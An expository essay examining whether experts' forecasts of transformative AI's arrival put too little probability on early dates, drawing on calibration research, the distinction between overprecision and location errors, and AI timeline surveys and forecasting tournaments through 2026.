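# Overprecision in the early tail of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

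## Arrival forecasts, probability intervals and the early tail

Overprecision is too much certainty that one's own estimate is accurate. People show it when true values fall outside the ranges they give more often than they said would happen. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive give or imply such ranges, and some experts have given almost no probability to an arrival in the near future. A forecast's early tail covers dates well before the forecaster's middle estimate. Experts who gave this tail too little probability may have been too sure of their estimate, or they may have put the entire forecast too late, and the two mistakes call for different remedies. The early tail matters out of proportion to its probability because safety measures take time to prepare and an early arrival leaves the least time for them.

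### What the forecasts are about

Karnofsky (2016), writing for a grantmaker in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any of three developments would satisfy his more detailed definition. The first is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of all wages worldwide in 2016. The third is a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive the transition itself. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify without matching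 people at everything, if it sped up science enough.

The same grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, later reported that most people who read this definition thought it meant something much smaller, closer to the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion. Open Philanthropy meant a larger break in human well-being and power than the Black Death or the two world wars caused. It added that such an effect can be more or less locked in long before people feel most of it, as may have been true of the industrial revolution by 1810. Even forecasters who accept the definition therefore have to choose which date counts as arrival.

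Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more familiar term than transformative AI, but its meaning is less settled. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own standard is a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The differences between these standards now have practical consequences. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's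 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) notes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below but can't tell exactly when they enter.

Survey researchers have tried to define what they are forecasting more exactly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked separately about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive close together. For both,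 they instructed respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Yet in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question expressly set aside. The definition of HLMI also varies. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), one group of respondents received a version in which machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

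Sarma and colleagues usefully distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when it measurably changes economies or security. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

If reaching one target guarantees that a second has also been reached, the probability of the second by any given date cannot be lower than the probability of the first. Karnofsky thought that machines able to do most human professions would probably meet his detailed definition of transformative AI. On that view, someone who gives high-level machine intelligence a 5% chance within ten years should give transformative AI about 5% or more. This minimum doesn't apply if "transformative" refers to the upheaval itself, which could lag behind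 the capability by years.

### Reading an arrival distribution

An arrival distribution is a forecaster's set of probabilities for every possible date of arrival. Forecasters usually write it cumulatively, as the chance that arrival has happened by each year. If T is the time until arrival, the distribution is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which never decreases as t grows. Here is an invented example.

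| Years after the forecast | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 15 | 35% |
| 21 | 50% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 63 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here 21 years. The 80% interval runs from 7 years, when the chance reaches 10%, to 63 years, when it reaches 90%. The forecaster therefore puts a 10% chance on arrival before the interval and another 10% on arrival after it or never. The chance of arrival within five years, shown on the first line, is 5%.

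The interval is lopsided, extending 14 years below the median and 42 above it. This is common in arrival forecasts, because the wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, and it makes any single number a poor summary. In this example (the figures follow a lognormal curve, a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the waiting time), the likeliest single year is about the tenth, yet the forecaster thinks there is only a 19% chance of arrival by then. The median is a better summary, but a listener who hears "21 years" will probably not picture a one-in-twenty chance within five. Forethought remarks that academics hope people will take a named year as a median, while most people take it as the date when they can start complaining if nothing has happened.

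An 80% interval also leaves the early tail unspecified. Someone who says only "7 to 63 years" has placed 10% before year seven without saying how it is spread, so the chance within five years could be anything from zero to 10%. Surveys have the same problem. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the dates by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probability questions), and the other half for the probability by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (fixed-year questions). They then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. A reader can take a five-year probability from that curve, but it may depend as much on the curve's shape as on what the respondent believed.

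### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events occur. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, describe it as a relation between subjective probabilities and long-run frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them happen. For intervals, the corresponding measure is the hit rate, the share that contain the true value. If a forecaster gives a hundred 80% intervals, about eighty should contain the true value, and if only fifty do, the forecaster was overconfident.

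That shortfall is the usual sign of overprecision, one of three things that psychologists have called overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes them with examples from school. A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, has overestimated her performance. If she believes her score was the best in the class when half the class did better, she has ranked herself too high against others, which the paper calls overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is correct, and the belief need not be about oneself. It can be about the length of the Nile, for example. In the paper's formal version, an overprecise person's probability distribution is narrower than reality warrants.

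The three forms of overconfidence can point in opposite directions within one person. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, describe someone who is sure of having scored below 60% on an exam and come last, but who actually scored 75%, around the class average. This person underrated both the score and the ranking, but was still overprecise because they were too sure of both. Similarly, an AI researcher who is certain that human-level machines are a century away may be too modest about what the field can do and still be too sure of the date.

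Moore and Healy also warn that one form of question makes these errors impossible to tell apart. Suppose an experimenter asks someone whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure they are of the answer. If the figure they give is too high, they have both overrated their own performance and been too certain of a fact. A statement that there is a 1% chance of transformative AI by some date has a similar weakness on its own, because it gives only one point on the curve, and curves of very different shapes pass through that point.

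### Too narrow and too late

If an 80% interval with equal tails is well calibrated, the true value should fall before it a tenth of the time and after it a tenth of the time. These rates may be off because the distribution is too narrow, which is overprecision in the strict sense of Moore and Healy's formal definition, or because it has a reasonable width but is in the wrong place, which is a location error.

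If the invented forecast above is the one that the evidence warranted, two faulty versions of it can look alike. The first keeps the median of 21 years but narrows the interval. The second moves everything later but keeps the proportions, so the interval still runs from a third of the median to three times the median. All the figures are illustrative and calculated from the same kind of curve.

| Forecast | 80% interval (years) | Median (years) | Chance within 5 years | Chance of taking over 63 years |
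|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted | 7 to 63 | 21 | 5% | 10% |
| Too narrow | 10.5 to 42 | 21 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Too late | 16 to 144 | 48 | 0.4% | 38% |

The two faulty forecasters give the same probability that transformative AI will arrive within the next five years, about a twelfth of what it should be. One forecast has exactly the right median but is too narrow. The other is too late, and its interval is more than twice as wide in years as the warranted one, so it does not look overprecise. The two forecasts differ in the late tail, where the narrow one again assigns too little probability and the late one assigns far too much.

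An interval that is too narrow and one that is too late can have similar hit rates, so only the direction of the misses distinguishes them. Suppose the arrival times of a hundred separate technologies were scattered as in the warranted forecast, and each faulty forecaster gave one 80% interval for all of them. The narrow interval would contain about 58 of the arrivals and the late one about 61, so both forecasters would look overprecise to much the same degree. But the narrow interval would miss about 21 on each side, while 38 technologies would arrive before the late interval opened and one after it closed.

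A misplaced centre and too narrow a spread are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Someone who knows their centre might be wrong should spread their probability more widely. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues attribute overprecision to people neglecting their own uncertainty about where the distribution belongs. On their account, a forecaster whose centre is too late may have both chosen a poor centre and doubted it too little.

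### What one event can show

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and a single event cannot show whether a probability was right. Arrival within five years would conclusively refute only a forecaster who had given it a probability of exactly zero. A forecaster who had said 5% could fairly reply that events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and one who had said 0.4% could make the same kind of argument, though less plausibly.

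Arrival within five years would still be evidence for the first forecaster over the second. The first gave it a probability of 5% and the second 0.4%, so a neutral observer should shift the odds between them by a factor of about twelve in favour of the first. The observer should shift the odds even further towards a third person who had said 50%, but that would not make 50% the right figure given what anyone knew at the time. Five years without arrival would be even less informative, since the first two forecasters gave that outcome probabilities of 95% and 99.6%.

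Checking calibration requires many questions with known answers, and long-range forecasters of AI have had few. Kadane and Lichtenstein reviewed theorems showing that a perfectly coherent forecaster can always expect to be calibrated if they learn the answer to every earlier question before answering the next. Without that feedback, the expectation holds only under further conditions on how the events relate to one another. Someone forecasting an arrival decades away gets no feedback on that question, but they can get it on proxy milestones, which are specific AI achievements that anyone can check, such as a victory at a particular game or a score on a particular exam. There are enough of these milestones to count hits and misses, though a forecaster who misjudges exam scores may still be right about when transformative AI will arrive.

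## The evidence that people's intervals are too narrow, and the reasons offered

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested calibration by asking people for intervals around quantities whose true values can be checked. The intervals are nearly always too narrow. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early experiments and found that 20% to 50% of true values lay outside intervals that should have missed only 2%. How much too narrow the intervals are depends on how the question is worded, how far ahead people have to look and how often they learn the answers, so these details matter when applying the results to transformative AI.

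### Students and almanac questions

Much of this research goes back to Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as an unpublished draft from 1969. They asked Harvard business students who knew the basics of decision analysis to name five values for each uncertain quantity. The middle three were the median and the two quartiles, and the true value should fall between the quartiles half the time. Alpert and Raiffa gave four groups different instructions for the outermost two values.

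| Outer values requested | Share of true values that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% points | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% points | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | not defined | 38% |

Students who gave the 0.1% and 99.9% points should have set them much further apart than students who gave the 1% and 99% points. But true values fell outside their ranges almost as often as outside the other group's, and about 200 times as often as their own statements implied. The middle of the distributions was also too narrow, with twice as many true values outside the quartiles as inside, according to a passage that *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes from the draft. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa also fitted a smooth curve to the three middle values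 and read the extremes off the curve, which produced just as many misses. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to AI forecasts would similarly carry over any error in the answers they were fitted to.

Training reduced overprecision but did not eliminate it. Alpert and Raiffa asked further groups to assess ten quantities, gave them a long report on their results, urged them to spread their extreme values, and then asked them to assess ten more. The share of true values outside the 98% intervals fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in another, but it should have been about 2%.

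Ignorance of the subject can't be the full explanation. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Brown (1973), who gave 31 people a long historical record with each of 14 questions. With a question about consumer prices in December 1970, for example, participants saw the index for every quarter since March 1962. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% intervals. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest figures in the record as the ends of their intervals.

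Answers fall outside people's intervals much less often on some questions. When Selvidge (1975) asked students to estimate things such as how many of their fellow students preferred one drink to another, only 7% to 10% of the answers fell outside the 98% intervals. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn that an experimenter who puts a few questions to many people may happen to choose misleading ones. The figures in the table are therefore better evidence that intervals are too narrow than of how much too narrow they generally are.

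The wording of the request matters too. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer, and others for two separate numbers, one they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high. The two requests are equivalent, since each leaves a 10% chance at either end. But the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and the separate bounds 57%. Soll and Klayman suggested that people who have to produce two numbers search their memories twice and find more evidence, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020). Some of the intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be to be well calibrated.

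### Professionals on their own subjects

Physicists publish an error bar with each measurement of a constant such as the speed of light, and later, more precise measurements test it. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old estimates of several constants with newer ones and counted how often a new result lay more than 2.3 standard deviations from an old one, which should happen about 2% of the time if errors follow a bell curve. New results often fell outside the old error bars. CCSP (2008), a draft report by the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that the officially recommended values were an attempt to allow for sources of error that a single laboratory might reasonably leave out of its calculation.

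Physicists can calculate an error bar from the scatter of repeated readings, but the scatter doesn't show a fault that shifts every reading by the same amount. Physicists whose readings share such a fault will agree closely and all be wrong. AI researchers who agree about dates could likewise all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken assumption about the pace of progress.

Finance chiefs have a worse record. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys run at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, in which executives gave 80% intervals for the coming year's return on the US stock market. The actual return fell inside 36% of more than 13,300 intervals. The executives' calibration was worst in turbulent periods, when they lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough. The result is less firm than the number of forecasts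 suggests, because ten years of quarterly surveys cover only about forty overlapping outcomes, and a single crash can make nearly everyone miss at once. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to twelve years and found that the intervals were consistently too narrow, though the forecasts were not too high or too low on average.

Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters divide their probability among ranges set by the survey's organisers, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported that the economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, and that when they were completely certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time. A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry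 Journal (2024) adds that they showed little sign of optimism. Like the finance chiefs, they were too sure without leaning consistently in one direction.

Overprecision also grows the further ahead people forecast. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared the uncertainty that economists in the same survey stated between 1982 and 2022 with their actual errors. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the two roughly matched, according to Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog. Campbell and Moore's averages suggest that near-term forecasts were less well calibrated than that. Beyond a year, the economists were too confident. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) attributes this to economists underestimating how much conditions can change over long periods. Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) found the same pattern on a much smaller scale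 among students managing a simulated factory. The students' intervals missed 7% of outcomes one day ahead, 24% two days ahead and 32% three days ahead.

Unlike these studies, *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) compared experts with novices on the same questions. The researchers asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry, so that each group was expert on one half. Where the answer was a percentage, the experts' intervals contained it 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, which was not a reliable difference. The midpoints of the experts' intervals were closer to the correct answers, which should have raised their hit rate, but their intervals were also narrower, which cancelled the gain. Where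 the answer was a quantity, experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this was because the students could not make their intervals wide enough for industry figures that ran into the billions.

McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, and the students expected experts to be right 75% of the time. People who read forecasts by AI researchers may be making the same mistake. The researchers' knowledge is a good reason to take their medians more seriously than a layperson's, but it does little to justify trusting the width of their ranges.

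### Why the ranges come out narrow

One explanation is anchoring. People start from a best guess and move away from it until the values no longer seem plausible, but stop too soon. A forecaster whose best guess is 21 years might work backwards, begin to feel doubtful at around ten years and give that as the 10% point when the evidence warrants seven. Pitz (1974) thought that people's best guesses influenced their other answers too much. But if anchoring were the main cause, starting with the middle of the distribution should produce narrower ranges, and Selvidge found the opposite. When students gave the median and quartiles before the extremes, 8% of true values fell outside their ranges, compared with 16% when students began with the extremes.

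Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) proposed instead that people reason sensibly from the cases they remember but treat those few cases as the whole population. Someone estimating how long a technology will take might recall four others and note how widely their development times varied. Four cases will usually leave out the rare extremes, and their average will also differ somewhat from the population average.

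To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that the true values follow a bell curve and that a person remembers four of them at random, then calculates intervals from the mean and standard deviation of those four as though both were exact. An intended 80% interval will contain the next case about 61% of the time, and an intended 98% interval about 83% of the time. Misses roughly double for the 80% interval but rise more than eightfold for the 98% interval, so the error has a larger proportional effect in the tails.

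The same account implies that people should do better when the experimenter names a value and asks for its probability, because the share of remembered cases that lie beyond a fixed value is right on average, however few cases there are. In an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975), 34% of true values fell outside the 98% intervals of people who named values for given probabilities, compared with 5% for people who gave probabilities for named values. If this holds for AI surveys, fixed-year questions should produce less overprecision than fixed-probability questions.

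But estimates that are right on average can still be wrong for most individuals. If something happens in 5% of cases, a person who remembers four cases has an 81% chance of remembering none where it happened. Most people who estimated the chance from the four cases they remembered would therefore put it at zero, while a few would say 25% or more. In the same way, many experts in a group could give an early arrival no probability even though the group's average is about right.

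According to Soll and colleagues, the uncertainty that people neglect comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance events such as a future coin toss. Most of the uncertainty about transformative AI also comes from a lack of knowledge, because there are no past arrivals to sample.

Yaniv and Foster argue that people give narrow ranges because they want them to be useful as well as correct. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide estimate is correct, yet many people would still prefer the narrow one. Everyday feedback encourages this preference, because a listener can see at once that a range is too wide to be useful but may wait years to learn whether it contained the truth.

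### Whether narrow ranges can be reasonable

The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern build on this idea and argue that narrow intervals may not be a sign of overconfidence. On their account, people who seem to be stating 90% intervals are really making guesses, and a good guess balances the chance of being right against the number of alternatives it rules out. They score a guess as P × J^s, where P is the probability that the guess is true, s is the share of possible answers it excludes and J is the value the speaker places on being informative. In a race between three candidates with chances of 45%, 35% and 20%, naming only the favourite excludes two-thirds of the answers and naming the top two excludes one-third. Naming only the favourite scores higher once J exceeds about 6. In their simulations, people with perfectly calibrated beliefs gave intervals that missed the true answer far too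 often at values of J only a little above 3 or 4.

This would explain why people give intervals of about the same width whether an experimenter asks for 75% or 99% confidence. Participants who had just given ten 90% intervals estimated that about six of them were correct, which suggests that they were never 90% confident in each one. The difference that Soll and Klayman found also fits this explanation. A narrower range is more informative, but a higher lower bound is no more informative than a lower one, so people who give the bounds separately have less reason to move them closer together.

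Several findings count against this as a complete explanation. Separate bounds that should have contained 80% of the true values still contained only 57%. Hession and McCarthy (1974) urged students to make sure that half of their probability lay between their quartiles, and most of those who then changed their answers moved the quartiles closer together. People who privately believed in wider ranges should have moved them apart. Pickhardt and Wallace found as many misses when course credit depended on the answers as when it did not. Pitz had six people divide their uncertainty into three equally likely parts and, a few days later, choose among bets on those parts. Betting gave them no reward for being informative, yet they strongly preferred the middle part, which should have been the worst bet if it was too narrow. Six people is a very small sample. The economists in the Survey of Professional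 Forecasters, who had no range to narrow, were also overprecise.

The defence is weakest where a reader needs the probability of the tail itself. Suppose a planner is considering a safety measure that helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years, and is worth adopting if the chance of that is above 2%. The planner consults someone with the invented forecast described earlier, which has a median of 21 years and a 5% chance of arrival within five.

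If the planner asks when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster with a J of 5 who thinks in five-year steps up to a century would answer "in 5 to 35 years", while believing that this has only a 68% chance of being right. (This is an illustrative calculation using Dorst and Mandelkern's formula.) The answer leaves out 5% of the forecaster's probability at the early end and 28% at the late end, because each distant year is unlikely and leaving it out reduces the chance of being right the least. A preference for informative answers would therefore cut a lopsided arrival forecast mostly at its late end.

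If the planner asks instead for the chance of arrival within five years, a preference for informative answers gives the expert no reason to choose a lower number, because 0.4% is no more informative than 5%. But an answer of 0.4% would lead the planner to reject a measure that was worth funding. Dorst and Mandelkern's argument may excuse an expert who gives a narrow range in conversation, but it can't excuse a probability near zero in answer to a fixed-year question.

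### Forecasters who were well calibrated

Weather forecasters show that overprecision isn't inevitable. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature. The actual temperature fell outside these intervals 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other, close to the expected 25%. But this skill may be limited. In a study by Staël von Holstein (1971), participants forecast temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, and about 30% of results fell outside their 98% ranges.

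The strongest contrary evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without an hour's training in probability. Overconfidence was 4.3 percentage points among untrained people working alone and 0.7 points among trained teams.

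It isn't clear why even the untrained volunteers did so well. The organisers scored every forecast and published rankings, and the volunteers had to give a probability to every possible outcome. Feedback does not seem to explain the result, because the volunteers were well calibrated from the start and did not improve with further years of experience. Finance chiefs also learn each year whether they were right, but they benefit little. After a miss they widened their ranges by about 7.5 percentage points when they needed a further 23.1, according to Benefits Canada's report on the study by Boutros and colleagues, and even those with the longest records never became calibrated. Prims and Moore conclude that large amounts of practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people seldom get it.

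The volunteers were worst calibrated when they claimed certainty. They did so in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in 84% of those, compared with 90% when they said 95%. Their claims of certainty were especially unreliable soon after a question opened. However, the sponsor had tried to exclude questions whose outcomes it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so these claims were usually about questions that informed people considered open. Claims of certainty would probably be wrong less often on questions chosen without that filter.

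The tournament's questions were also short-range, staying open for 114 days on average and mostly closing within a year. Moore and colleagues contrast their results with Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who had no training in probability and little clear feedback. Those experts were about 3 points overconfident on short-term questions outside their own fields and more than 20 points overconfident on long-term questions within them. An AI researcher who forecasts the arrival of transformative AI is in much the same position as those experts were when answering long-term questions in their own fields.

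### From many questions to one distant date

Forecasts of transformative AI have all the conditions that went with the worst calibration. The date may be decades away, no feedback on it will come in time to help, and the forecasters are experts in the field. None of these studies measured calibration over several decades, but economists were too confident when forecasting more than a year ahead. Students, economists and tournament volunteers all gave unreliable extreme probabilities, and a near-zero probability of early arrival is also extreme.

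The miss rate for 98% intervals ranged from 5% to 50% across the experiments, depending on the questions and the method, so no one can use it to calculate how much to adjust an expert's 1% estimate. The largest errors came from people who chose their own ranges. Many AI experts instead gave probabilities for fixed years, a format in which Seaver and colleagues found much less overprecision.

A low hit rate also doesn't show whether outcomes tended to fall below the range or above it. In Staël von Holstein's weather study, a quarter of the results fell in the low tail, where only 7% were expected, and another quarter fell in the high tail, where 21% were expected. The low tail was therefore far too thin, while the high tail was nearly right. Finance chiefs and economists erred in both directions over many years, so their errors averaged out. A forecast of one arrival date has no other errors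 to offset its own, and the choice of past technologies to compare with AI could shift the entire forecast as well as narrow it.

The experiments provide strong evidence because they test people on many unrelated quantities, such as prices, populations and temperatures. Experts on AI are all forecasting the same date, and they share many assumptions. If transformative AI arrives early, thousands of them may be wrong, but as evidence of overprecision their errors will be closer to one miss than to thousands of independent ones.

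## How much probability experts gave to early arrival

In the main surveys since 2012, AI researchers' combined answers put the chance of human-level machines at about 10% within a decade or less. Some experts gave early arrival almost no chance, mainly in a 2022 forecasting tournament and in answers to a question about automating every occupation. Participants in a well-known 2016 poll stated no probabilities, although its results also seem to show a figure of zero.

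### Polls that asked for a single answer

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are honoured for long-standing contributions to the field. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 Fellows replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

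Each Fellow could choose only one answer, so the zero is a number of people, not a probability. Suppose every Fellow had held the invented forecast used earlier, with a median of 21 years. Each would have given a 19% chance to the first ten years, 39% to the next fifteen and 42% to any later date or never. Fellows who chose the most likely period would have answered "more than 25 years", and those who chose the period containing their median would have answered "10 to 25 years". Nobody would have chosen the first ten years, even though everyone gave them a 19% chance.

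Etzioni presented the result as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that his figures were consistent with an earlier survey Bostrom had cited. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, while arguing publicly that the risk deserved attention.

Two older polls have the same limitation. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would have adult human intelligence, and almost none chose a date within ten years. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 6 of 123 participants thought that machines might simulate every aspect of human intelligence within ten years, and 50 said never.

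### Surveys that asked for probabilities

Müller and Bostrom (2016) include Michie's figures and those from the 2006 conference in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that did ask for probabilities. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They received replies from 170 of about 550 people. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, so the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of such machines within about ten years.

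Critics questioned who these respondents were. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of them were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. But the two groups gave similar median dates for a 10% chance of arrival, 2022 for the conference participants and 2024 for the most cited authors. Only two of the 170 respondents said that the chance would never reach 10%.

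Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began a larger series of surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which received replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked some respondents about machines that could outdo people at every task, a harder target than Müller and Bostrom's, and others about the automation of every occupation. Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers responded, and averaged the individual forecasts each time.

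| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all occupations | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2016, researchers answering the tasks question gave a 10% chance of human-level machines within nine years. That period fell to seven years in 2022 and four in 2023. Reporting only that AI researchers expected human-level machines in 2047 leaves this out. Grace led another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

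The averages also conceal wide disagreement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual answers from 2023. Among respondents who stated the chance that machines would be able to do all tasks within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%. At least 15% of them answered 0%, and a similar share answered 50% or more. For full automation of occupations within ten years, the mean was 6% but the median was 0%, so at least half of the respondents gave it no chance. The charge of near-zero probabilities therefore does fit many AI researchers, at least on the question about occupations.

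### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, rejected early arrival most confidently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where they spent four months making forecasts, arguing about them in teams and revising them. For one question, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the medians.

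| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The gap between 1% and 9% is often quoted, but the 9% is the median of only five people's estimates. The wider group of experts, which included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks, gave estimates closer to the superforecasters' for 2030 and closer to the AI experts' for 2050. Discussion during the tournament reduced the spread of the superforecasters' estimates on this question by 42% and roughly tripled the spread of the AI experts' estimates.

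A second question set a lower bar, an AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other specified tests. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, which leaves about 5% for arrival before 2035. The AI experts' interval began in 2029. So the superforecasters still doubted that such a system would arrive by the early 2030s, even though this question didn't depend on Bostrom's opinion.

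Superforecasters' answers were less consistent over longer periods. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% to AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or cause a comparable transformation. Superforecasters in the tournament had given a chance of about 21% to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI existed. The tournament paid for accuracy and the survey did not, which may explain part of the difference. The survey's median for 2070 fell to 3.8% when the question defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year.

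In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a higher probability for 2030 by modelling when someone would be able to afford the computing power needed to train transformative AI. Her model gave about 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050. Cotra expected these probabilities to be too high for the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even if the computing power were affordable. When Hadshar's team replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' estimates, the probability for 2030 fell to about 3%. Cotra's own median arrival date was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.

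### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as a three-year project to track the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that could do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

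Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median answer to the first question as 80%. If it does happen, they put the chance of its happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050. The results are approximate, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a misleading summary of their answers.

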